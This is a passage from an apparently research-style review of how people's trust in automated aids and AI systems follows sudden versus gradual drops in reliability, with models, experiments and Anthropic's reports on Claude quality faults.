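The next table compares four speeds of decline. Extra errors are those beyond what an unchanged program would have made by the same image.

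| The 20-point loss takes | Images to reach 100 to 1 | Points lost by then | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| 50 images | 62 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 200 images | 147 | 14.7 | 11 |
| 1,000 images | 416 | 8.3 | 17 |

Detecting the 200-image drift takes five times as many images as detecting the sudden fall, but the program makes less than twice as many extra errors in the meantime. The slowest decline takes the longest to detect, but the program has lost only 8 points by then. If the observer acts on the evidence at once, the program never gets as bad as it is immediately after a sudden fall.

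These lags start at the first image of the decline. If the lag instead starts when the program has lost 10 points, it is 47 images for the 200-image drift.

An observer who looks for the wrong kind of change does much worse. Suppose she asks only whether reliability is still 90% or fell to 70% at the start. The record of a program that is 85% reliable still looks more like that of a 90% program than that of a 70% one. On average, each image is evidence against a fall until reliability drops below about 81%. After 86 images, the evidence is typically about 140 to 1 in favour of no fall, even though reliability has already dropped by almost nine percentage points. The evidence reaches 100 to 1 in favour of a fall only at about image 205, after the drift has ended.

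The cumulative-sum detector avoids part of this delay because its score cannot drop below zero. Without chance variation, it would reach the same level of evidence at around image 170.

### Why the total error can be the same

Suppose instead that the radiologist follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, and that her estimate is correct before the decline. The table shows how much her estimate exceeds the true reliability, on average, just before each image.

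| Image since the decline began | Overestimate after a sudden fall | Overestimate during and after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.1 points |
| 11 | 12.0 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 46 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

After a sudden fall, her error starts at 20 points and drops below 2 after 45 outcomes. During the drift, her error rises and levels off near 2 points, because each outcome then corrects 5% of the error, or 0.1 points, and reliability falls by the same amount before the next image.

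Whether trust stays wrong for longer with a sudden fall or a slow drift depends on how large an error has to be to count. With the sudden fall, her trust is more than 5 points too high for 28 images, while the drift never produces an error that large. But her trust is more than 1 point too high for 59 images with the sudden fall and for 200 with the drift.

To compare the totals, count one *point-trial* for each point of error on each image. Let *g*ₜ be the average gap just before image *t*, *d*ₜ the number of points of reliability lost since the previous image, and α the learning rate. Each outcome removes the fraction α of the old gap, and each further loss of reliability adds to what remains:

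$$g_t = (1-\alpha)\,g_{t-1} + d_t$$

Now add up both sides over all images, from before the decline until the gap has closed. If *G* is the sum of the gaps and *L* the total loss of reliability, then

$$G = (1-\alpha)\,G + L \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = \frac{L}{\alpha}$$

For a loss of 20 points and a rate of 0.05, *G* is 20/0.05 = 400 point-trials. The equation doesn't include the speed of the decline, so the total is 400 whether the loss takes one image, 200 or 1,000. If the loss were spread over 1,000 images, her average error would never exceed 0.4 points.

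The result holds for any learning rate, but a slower learner accumulates more total error. In the ship-classification experiments, the fitted slow learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04. At a rate of 0.01, a 20-point loss produces a total error of 2,000 point-trials. The error during the 200-image drift grows to almost 9 points, which is large enough to matter but less than half the initial error after a sudden fall.

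Even if the total error is the same, a sudden fall does more harm than a slow decline when large errors are disproportionately harmful. For example, if harm grows with the square of the error, the sudden fall causes nearly six times as much harm.

Suppose the radiologist is right 80% of the time on her own and follows the program whenever she believes it is better than she is. After a sudden fall, the program is 10 points worse than she is, and she follows it for 14 images too many, so she makes about 1.4 extra errors. The drift misleads her for longer, about 20 images, but the program is never more than 2 points worse than she is during that time, so she makes only about 0.2 extra errors.

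### When a slow decline does leave more error

The delta rule gives the same total because it corrects the same proportion of every discrepancy, small or large. People who learn faster after a surprise correct a greater proportion of large discrepancies. *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating* (Nassar, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) starts from the principle that an unexpected outcome should have more influence when a fundamental change in the environment caused it. Such a learner can correct quickly after a sudden fall in reliability, but a gradual decline may never produce a discrepancy large enough to speed up the correction.

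Under the two-rate rule, which fitted the ship-classification estimates best overall, the user reports a slow estimate unless a fast one differs from it by more than a threshold. The following calculation applies the rule to a larger loss of reliability, from 90% to 30%. It uses rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points, which are close to many of the fitted averages. It follows the average course of both estimates and ignores chance variation for now.

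After a sudden fall in reliability, the two estimates are more than 30 points apart after two outcomes, so the user switches to the fast one, which is less than 1 point too high after ten outcomes. If reliability falls by the same amount over 200 images, the slow estimate settles about 10 points above the true reliability and the fast one about 1 point above it. These estimates are only 9 points apart, too close for her to switch, so she keeps reporting the slow one throughout.

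The drift causes more total error than the sudden fall. Her error adds up to 60/0.03 = 2,000 point-trials over the whole drift and about 1,180 after the sudden fall. Much of the second total comes from an oddity of the rule, which returns her to the slow estimate as soon as the two estimates are within 30 points of each other, when the slow one is still almost 30 points too high. If she stayed with the fast estimate, the total after the sudden fall would be even smaller, at about 190.

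With these values, a decline slower than about one point per image cannot trigger the switch on its average course, and a sudden fall can trigger it only if the loss is larger than about 40 points. For the radiologist's 20-point loss, the estimates are never more than about 15 points apart even when the fall is sudden, so both speeds again give the same total, 667 point-trials. Drift is therefore worse than a sudden fall only when the loss is large enough that it would have startled the user if it had happened at once.

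Under Gallistel's rule, by contrast, evidence against the current estimate accumulates during a drift even if no single outcome is surprising. A user who followed this rule would keep the old estimate for a while and then revise it in steps, much as the ideal observer eventually becomes convinced of the change. A drift can go unnoticed indefinitely only if the user compares recent experience with a long-run estimate that is also declining.

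### What single errors do to these averages

Real users see only correct and incorrect outputs, and these don't follow the smooth courses above. Foucault and Meyniel point out in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* that how much an observation should change a person's beliefs depends on whether it comes from random fluctuation. If an aid reports a temperature, a single reading far from the expected value can reveal that something has changed, whereas a single right or wrong answer can't.

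Under the delta rule, chance does not alter the average estimate, so the mean estimate of many radiologists with the same learning rate would follow the calculated course as the program drifts. But a single person's estimate varies around its average by about 5 points when the program is 90% reliable and about 7 points when it is 70% reliable, so an average lag of 2 points would be too small to see in one person's answers.

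Chance matters more for a rule with a threshold. Under the two-rate rule with the same values, two errors in a row are enough to make a user who starts at 90% switch to the fast estimate, which is then 38%. The probability that two outputs in a row are wrong is 1% when the program is 90% reliable, 9% at 70% and 49% at 30%. The user of a drifting program will therefore switch now and then, and more often as the program gets worse. This lowers her average estimate, so the drift does less damage than the smooth calculation suggests.

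But the early switches last only until one or two correct outputs bring the estimates back together. She then returns to the slow estimate, which has hardly changed. Her answers would show a few brief drops in confidence well before the slow estimate caught up.

### Has anyone compared the two directly?

No published experiment on automation, robots or AI seems to have varied how fast reliability falls while keeping everything else the same, including the total loss. In the ship-classification experiments, every change was sudden. The declining aid in the soil experiment lost ten points per block, but no group lost the same 50 points at once. Tan and colleagues do not say how the losses in their scratch experiment were spread over time.

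Such an experiment would need to follow people for a long time, because either kind of decline could look worse depending on when the researchers measured trust. If they compared the groups when each aid first reached 70%, the delta rule predicts that trust would be 20 points too high in the sudden group, which would have had no experience of the loss, and 2 points too high in the drift group, which would have had 200 trials of it. If they compared the groups at trial 200, the sudden group would have caught up and the drift group would still be 2 points too high.

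The difference in error between a drift and a sudden fall could also be small. In the example with a 60-point loss, the drift causes about 820 more point-trials of error than the sudden fall if the user returns to the slow estimate. That averages less than 3 points over 300 trials, while the scatter in the ship-classification answers was between 10 and 21 points.

### How people follow gradual changes in other tasks

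*Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability* (Ricci and Gallistel, 2017) provides the best detailed record of people following a gradually changing probability. Nine people each drew 10,000 red or green rings, one at a time, from a simulated box. They used a slider to show what proportion of the rings they thought were green, and could move it whenever they wished. The researchers told them that the proportion would change without warning, but not whether it would change suddenly or gradually, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

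For four participants, the proportion of green rings rose and fell in a regular wave between 0% and 100%, with 200 draws per cycle. For the other five, the proportion stayed constant for long stretches and moved smoothly between levels at irregular intervals. All nine left the slider still for many draws and then moved it, although the proportion never jumped. The wave group moved it about once every 13 draws and the irregular group about once every 29. People may use a slider this way even if their opinion changes more smoothly.

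Ricci and Gallistel counted the draws from each change (a turning point, or the start or end of a constant stretch) to the participant's next slider movement in the right direction. The median of the participants' median delays was 29 draws. The average was 31.5 draws in the wave group and 41.2 in the irregular group. Overall, participants responded to 92% of the changes.

In the wave group, the proportion would have moved about 23 points from its peak by the time of the average response. Much of this delay came from the small number of informative draws. When the box has just reached 100% green and starts to change, the next 31 or 32 draws include only two or three red rings on average, and participants needed few of these to react.

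The radiologist's task would be harder. The proportion in the wave moved by one point per draw on average, ten times as fast as her program declines. The participants also had no other task, knew that changes would come and saw every outcome, since the colour of each ring was plain. None of them had built up habits or goodwill towards the box from using it in a job. The experiment shows that people can follow a fairly rapid drift under good conditions, but it provides little evidence about a decline that takes months.

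At the end, all four people in the wave group remarked without prompting that the proportion had changed periodically. When they moved the slider, they were also more likely than the irregular group to move it in the right direction. The delta-rule calculation, which gives a 2-point lag, assumes that the user never notices a trend. A user who has noticed that her program loses a point every ten images can remove the lag by subtracting the expected loss in advance. Ricci and Gallistel similarly suggest that, in Gallistel's model, a memory of earlier change points could provide the direction and speed of the trend.

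*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) reports three experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues while the relation between the cues and the outcome changed abruptly or gradually. Participants responded to both kinds of change, and there was no evidence that they adapted in qualitatively different ways.

The delta rule predicts that a slow decline leaves trust wrong for longer, because the same learning process produces a small, long error during a slow decline and a large, short one after a sharp failure. But people could adapt to both kinds of change in the same general way and still be slower with one of them. An aid's recommendation can serve as a cue in this kind of learning, but users usually see it as the work of a single system with a reputation, which may affect how they explain its errors.

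### The boiling frog and a failed replication

The strongest claim that people accept a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one comes from research on cheating, and one of its two authors no longer stands by it. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments in which people approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. Gino and Bazerman compared the result to the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies.

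In the first experiment, 76 people saw 16 photographs of jars that each contained about $10. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached about $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

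Participants may have approved estimates they did not believe. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. They faced a 10% chance of being checked and fined $5, an expected cost of 50 cents, so approving an estimate they knew was false could still make them a small profit. In the fourth experiment, 65 people instead earned $1 for every correct judgement. Approval was much rarer, but still more common in the gradual group (19%) than in the abrupt one (3%).

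Many Co-Authors has a web page on where the data for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* came from. Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. According to the page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and her co-author never had access to the raw data. FORRT's list of replication attempts for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* shows one failed replication of the paper, which may be the same one.

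A separate study of financial reporting, *Why financial executives do bad things*, also gives the idea little support. In it, auditors who evaluated executives' decisions did not react to a slippery-slope condition. The penny-jar figures therefore shouldn't count as evidence that people accept gradual decline more readily, whether in people or in machines.

Even if the effect had replicated, it would apply only to some aids. In the penny-jar task, anyone could see the estimate jump from $9.99 to $14.02 between two rounds without judging the jar. A program that sorts X-rays into normal and suspect gives the same two answers before and after it gets worse, so its user would see no such jump when its reliability fell suddenly. The delta rule predicts the opposite result just after the change, because the user of a program that fell suddenly still trusts it more than the user of one that declined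 slowly. The penny-jar task would be a better comparison for an aid that outputs a number, such as a sensor whose readings start to run high.

### When a sharp failure pushes trust too low

A sharp failure can also make people underestimate the aid's reliability. Suppose the radiologist follows the two-rate rule above, and a program she thinks is 90% reliable gets three images in a row wrong. Her reported estimate falls to about 25%. If the program's reliability has really dropped to 70%, her estimate is now 45 points too low, whereas before the three errors it was 20 points too high.

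If she keeps checking the program, two correct outputs bring her report back above 80%. But if she stops using it and no longer sees whether it is right, her report stays at 25%. After nine more images, her error totals 405 point-trials, more than the delta-rule user's total over the entire 200-image drift.

Low trust after a failure is not always an overreaction, because even an unbiased learner would take time to regain confidence in the aid, as people did in the ship-classification and driving experiments.

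Suppose the program drops to 70% for 30 images and then returns to 90%, and the radiologist follows the delta rule with a rate of 0.05. She overestimates its reliability by a total of 314 point-trials during the dip. When the program recovers, her estimate is 74%, almost 16 points too low, and she then underestimates its reliability by the same total. By the equation above, the two totals are equal because the drop and the recovery cancel out. An experiment would show that people overreact to a failure only if their estimates fell below the reduced reliability during the failure, or if the same person adjusted more slowly to the recovery than to the drop.

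Greater sensitivity to failures can produce such estimates, but it does so whether the decline is slow or sudden. In the example from the previous section, with rates of 0.02 after successes and 0.06 after failures, the user's estimate for a 90% reliable aid settles at 75%. If the aid's reliability suddenly falls to 70%, her estimate is at first only 5 points too high. It drops below the true reliability after about six more outcomes and ends up 26 points too low. If the fall is spread over 200 images, her average estimate is below the true reliability the whole time and ends up at the same level.

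Research on sudden changes outside automation has found both overreaction and underreaction. Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) reports three experiments in which people judged from a series of signals whether a system had shifted from one state, or regime, to another. The results fitted their *system-neglect hypothesis*, which holds that people react mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them, including how often it shifts and how informative its signals are. According to Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023), the findings show that people underreact more in unstable environments with precise signals and overreact more in stable environments with noisy ones.

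*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a study of 30 people, included both stable, noisy systems and unstable, precise ones. In the most stable and noisy system, a shift has a 1% chance of happening in each period, and a signal of the new regime is 1.5 times as likely after a shift as before it. After five such signals in a row, the probability of a shift is still only about 17%. In the most unstable and precise system, the chance of a shift is 10% per period and the signals are 9 times as likely after it, so two in a row raise the probability to 92%. A person who looks only at the signals and answers 50% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

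Many aids at work are closer to the first system. They change rarely, and each outcome is a weak signal, since an error only triples the odds that the radiologist's program has fallen to 70%. System neglect would then make her too quick to infer a decline from a run of errors, whether the program had failed suddenly, was drifting or had not changed. It gives no reason to expect her to be especially slow to suspect a drift.

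However, these tasks have only sudden shifts, and their participants had little chance to get used to a system. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, note that in the original experiments, how informative the signals were and how likely a shift was both changed after each of the 18 trials. This made the two features more noticeable, but it may also have kept participants from learning to adjust to them. A radiologist who has used one program for a year has had far more practice, and the program may never have changed in that time.

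Overreaction during a drift can later look like good calibration. If the radiologist sees an unlucky run of errors after 20 images and lowers her estimate to 75%, she is 13 points too low. If she keeps that estimate until image 150, when the program's true reliability has fallen to 75%, an experimenter who asks only then will find no error.

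## Do people's actions follow reliability more closely than their stated trust?

An estimate that is ten points too high does harm only if someone acts on it. In the soil experiments, participants' answers became more accurate as the aid improved, although their trust in it fell. Perhaps people's actions follow reliability even when their trust ratings do not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli tested this in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* by measuring dependence directly.

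Participants did the same colour task, and the aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. They first chose a colour, then saw the aid's recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Nobody told them which colour was correct. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's colour. The analysis excluded people whose first answers were less than 56.7% correct, leaving 80 of the 139 recruits.

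Trust did not change detectably in either group. The estimated slope for dependence was about +2 percentage points per block when the aid improved and about −3 when it declined. The slopes differed clearly between the groups (p < 0.001), although neither was significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05). The comparison between groups is the better evidence because practice or boredom should affect both groups equally and cancel out. Holland, Perry and Neyedli conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

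However, the changes were small. Participants would do best by never switching to the answer of a 50% reliable aid and always switching to the answer of a perfect one. Dependence could therefore have changed by 100 points, but the slopes amount to only 10 or 15 points over the whole experiment. Participants could have changed this much without learning anything about the aid.

### More switching without any learning

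As an aid improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the user are the user's mistakes, and with a perfect aid all of them are. People tend to make mistakes when the evidence they saw was weak, which is also when they are unsure and more willing to switch to the aid's answer. So as the aid improves, they will switch more often when it disagrees with them, even if their opinion of it never changes.

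Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, she switches to the aid's answer 60% of the time if her first answer was wrong and 40% of the time if it was right, regardless of how reliable the aid has been. These rates are invented, but a standard model of perceptual judgement gives similar ones. In that model, she switches whenever her impression of the picture is weaker than a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, she switches in 63% of disagreements when her first answer was wrong and 39% when it was right.

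| Aid's reliability | Disagreements in 50 trials | Share in which the aid is right | Share in which she switches | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 30% | 46% | 65% |
| 60% | 23 | 39% | 48% | 70% |
| 70% | 21 | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 80% | 19 | 63% | 53% | 79% |
| 90% | 17 | 79% | 56% | 83% |
| 100% | 15 | 100% | 60% | 88% |

Her dependence rises by 14 points, or almost 3 points per block, which is about as much as Holland, Perry and Neyedli measured. If the aid gets worse instead, her dependence falls by the same amount.

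Final accuracy is even weaker evidence that people adapt. If a user who is right with probability *q* switches in a fixed share *s* of all disagreements, and the aid is right with probability *r*, her final accuracy is

$$A = q + s\,(r - q)$$

For every point the aid improves, her accuracy rises by *s* points. If *q* is 70% and *s* is 50%, her accuracy rises from 60% to 85% as the aid's rises from 50% to 100%, even though her dependence stays constant. In the experiment, final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more strongly than dependence did.

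The same formula helps interpret the experiment in which Holland and Neyedli gave people feedback after every trial. They took the link between accuracy and reliability as a sign that people relied on the aid throughout. This is reasonable, since the link would disappear if *s* were zero, but it does not show that people relied on the aid more when it was more reliable. The group that started with the perfect aid had a stronger link, which suggests a larger *s*, and also reported more trust. The group that trusted the aid more may therefore have relied on it more, even though trust did not follow reliability over time.

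A better test would separate the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this by treating switches to correct advice and switches to wrong advice as different outcomes. The participant in the table switches at the same rate within each kind of disagreement in every block. Someone who had learned that the aid was improving would switch more often in both kinds. Holland, Perry and Neyedli counted switches without regard to who was right, but they recorded both answers on every trial, so their data should allow this check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and appropriate reliance, also argues that studies should assess whether adopting the advice was appropriate, as well as whether people adopted it.

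The composition of disagreements may also have influenced the acceptance rates in the ship-classification experiments of Hutchinson and colleagues.

### A last question that is the same for everyone

Experimenters can also design a study to remove the problem, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Students answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and it was right for about half of the students in each group. Any difference between groups on the fifth question must therefore come from the chatbot's record on the first four.

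In the experiment without feedback, the 128 students' switching did not appear to depend on the chatbot's record. On the first four questions, they switched in 83% of disagreements with the chatbot that was always right and in 53% with the one that was always wrong, but this difference was already present on the first question, when the chatbot had no record. On the fifth question, they switched in 90% of cases after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after an entirely wrong one.

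In a separate experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and the record did affect how often they switched. The switching rates on the fifth question were 95%, 80% and 61%.

The students without feedback had little confidence in their first answer to the fifth question, so almost everyone switched, which could have hidden any effect of the chatbot's record. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment in which the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 67% of students after a perfect record and 21% after a very poor one. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

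Stated opinion and behaviour also differed here, but in the opposite direction from the colour task. Students without feedback rated how often the chatbot had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-correct one 3.0 on average and the other two 4.0. Their ratings reflected its record to some extent, in a way that their actions on the fifth question did not.

These experiments support only part of the argument about disagreements. As it assumes, people who were less confident in their first answer were easier to persuade in all four experiments. But some students in the third experiment saw only a claim about which answer was correct, with no argument for it. Without feedback, they switched to 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones on the first four questions. Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen answers that the students were confident about, whether right or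 wrong, so a wrong answer was no longer a sign of weak evidence. In the conversations, the chatbot may have persuaded people of true answers more easily because it had better arguments for them. The calculation in the table works only if people are less sure when they are wrong, which is more plausible for blurry colour judgements than for trick questions about physics.

### What a flat rating can hide

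People may have learned about a system's reliability even if their trust ratings stay the same. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, they gave the same number as before.

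Biswas and colleagues found that stated beliefs moved, on average, about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (a slope of 0.49). Among the answers that changed, the slope was 0.95. The second slope overstates how closely participants followed Bayes' rule, because it excludes every time they did not react. But an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone learned nothing, because people may round their answers or, as with Gallistel's slider, not bother with small corrections.

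In the colour experiment, people had even less reason to change their trust ratings, because without feedback they could see only part of the aid's improvement or decline. If they also ignored small changes, their ratings could stay the same while they deferred to the aid slightly more or less often. The result therefore does not rule out a small change in opinion that appeared in people's choices before their ratings.

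### Why people keep using what they are using

It can take more to make an operator hand a plant over to a controller, or take it back, than to make someone switch colours with a click. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, modelled the operator's decision as a preference that builds up over time and leads to action only when it is strong enough.

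In the model, the operator has a belief *B* about how well the automation works, and trust *T* moves towards that belief by a fraction *s* at each step. Self-confidence *C* follows the operator's belief about their own manual control in the same way. The preference *P* for automatic control is the difference between the two:

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \varepsilon_n, \qquad P_n = T_n - C_n$$

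The term ε stands for random variation. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when *P* falls below −θ, and an operator using manual control switches to automatic only when *P* rises above +θ. Reliance therefore has inertia, both because trust changes slowly and because operators do not act on a small preference.

The threshold changes the comparison between slow and abrupt declines. Suppose the operator controls the plant by hand with 60% success, and the automation's reliability falls from 90% to 20%. Let *s* = 0.5 and θ = 27 points, the values Gao and Lee settled on, and assume for now that beliefs are accurate and there is no random variation.

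After a sudden fall, the preference goes from +30 points to −5, −22.5 and −31, so the operator takes over after three trials. If the automation instead loses one point per trial, it becomes worse than manual control after 30 trials, but the operator does not take over until about trial 58, when it is 28 points worse. The total shortfall across trials is 120 points for the sudden fall and about 406 for the slow one. With a plain delta rule, the total error in the estimate was the same at both speeds, but a threshold for action makes the total shortfall larger for the slow decline, even for someone whose estimate is almost perfect. If the automation settled at 40%, the operator would never take over at either speed, although manual control would be 20 points better.

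Random variation weakens this result. If the preference fluctuates with a standard deviation of 16 points, it will be below −27 on about one trial in twenty even when the automation and the operator are equally good. During a slow decline, the preference stays near that point for many trials, so the operator will often take over much sooner than trial 58. Enough variation could remove the disadvantage of the slow decline.

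The model also produces a difference between loss and recovery without giving failures extra weight. If the automation in the example suddenly returns to 90% after a long bad period, the operator takes five trials to hand control back to it, compared with three to take control away. Recovery is slower because the automation at its best is only 30 points better than manual control, barely more than the threshold, while at its worst it was 40 points worse.

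### Juice, faults and sound

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an experiment that See reported in 2002. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. They could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The first day had six training trials. Each of the other two days had six trials without faults, then ten with faults that grew larger. The faults affected the automation on one day and manual control on the other. Half of the participants heard a sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise.

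As the faults in the automation grew, more people switched to manual control. Within a trial, people spent nearly all or none of the time in automatic control, with little in between. Average use therefore fell gradually mainly because people switched at different times.

The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people used automatic control across the four conditions. Gao and Lee chose its parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, and each condition had only six people. They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with sound and manual faults first, where the chosen values gave a fit of 79%. The fit dropped to 6% without a threshold, but was still 77% with *s* = 1, which meant that trust had no inertia of its own. The data on use therefore strongly support a reluctance to switch, but give little evidence on whether slow-moving trust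 contributes to it.

Because every fault sequence grew in size, the experiment did not compare a gradual loss of reliability with a sudden one. Each trial also began in automatic control, so all participants could see how the automation was working.

Gao and Lee simulated a case Lee and See had described, in which operators can see the automation's performance only while using it. The simulated operators stopped using failing automation just as quickly as when its performance was always visible, but they stayed in manual control longer after it recovered. This could explain why recovery was incomplete in some studies and prompt in others. In the model, operators who no longer see the automation drift back towards their first impression of it, covering half the distance in about 34 steps with the chosen value. Someone who had liked the automation at first would therefore slowly regain a good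 opinion of it without new evidence. The pasteurisation experiment could barely test this assumption.

### Bets after a burst of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust with bets instead of ratings, partly because what people report can differ from what they do. Betting money gives people a reason to act on what they believe. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions were invented and had no real answers, so nobody could look them up. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their verdict, and then learned the outcome.

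Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time and displayed a confidence of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong, so participants could learn to use the displayed confidence to judge whether most answers were right. After ten questions, some groups saw a burst of wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then the AI returned to normal.

| Confident errors in the burst | People | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 |
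|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets (p = 0.24). Three errors lowered bets, and five lowered them the most. The estimated effects of seven and nine errors were smaller, but this may be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people.

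Bets hardly recovered. In the last 20 questions, the group that had seen five confident errors still bet 1.5 cents less than the group that had seen none, which is no smaller than the estimated drop of 1.4 cents. The other burst sizes showed roughly the same pattern. Ordinary lag does not explain this, because with a learning rate of 0.03, like the slow rates in the ship-classification experiments, about two-thirds of the effect of a five-error burst should have disappeared by then.

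People's verdicts recovered much better than their bets after a burst of errors. After question 40, people who had seen five errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% in the group without a burst. Gains and losses were equal, so someone who wanted only to maximise average winnings would have bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more than half sure. From question 19 onwards, the group without a burst won 207 cents on average and the five-error group won 158. Some of this gap arose because the five-error group stayed more cautious than their accuracy justified. But they couldn't know whether there would be another burst, and many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it.

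The bets also show that a measure of dependence has to be chosen carefully. Participants could win by correctly predicting that the AI was wrong, so a high bet meant they were confident that they could judge when the AI was right, not necessarily that they trusted its answers. In one group, the burst consisted of five *correct* answers with a displayed confidence of only 10% to 40%. The AI was briefly more reliable than before, but bets fell because the displayed confidence had misled participants, though they fell less than after confident errors.

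People also bet less on questions that the burst had not affected. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one type, bets fell more for that type (0.94 cents) than for the other (0.53 cents).

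## What happens when an AI system in use changes, and what helps its users keep up?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew when reliability changed and by how much. With an AI system in everyday use, often nobody knows these things, not even the company that runs it. Users may be the first to suspect a decline, but they also suspect declines that have not happened.

### Six faults in one family of models

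Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse. Claude is the company's family of language models. Anthropic's later report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes from March and April 2026 that affected its programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | Published size |
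|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | none |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | none |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | "slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
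| Loss of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | none |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 3% drop in one test |

The first fault was small at first. Some users complained in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spiked the same day. The engineers did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

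The first stage was hard to detect, even for the ideal observer described earlier. Suppose a user's requests normally succeed 90% of the time and every misdirected request fails, which surely exaggerates the harm. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the success rate falls to 89.3%, and the observer needs about 16,000 requests to reach 100-to-1 evidence. If 16% are misdirected, the success rate falls to 75.6%, and the observer needs only 54 requests.

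Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so few users had the average experience. A loss of less than one percentage point across the service could be large and sudden for one person and zero for another. This made the reports contradictory. Anthropic writes that its own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

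The jump on 29 August was much larger than the original fault, which is enough to explain why more people complained. Two other faults had also started a few days before. The episode therefore doesn't show that people overlook a slow decline and notice a sharp one.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026, and again neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Each change was abrupt for the users it affected, but the changes reached different users on different dates, so to Anthropic they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

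Both accounts come from the company whose product failed, and they give better evidence about why it failed than about how much its reliability changed. Neither reports the proportion of correct answers before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can compare users' judgements with the product's true reliability.

### Complaints without a clear decline

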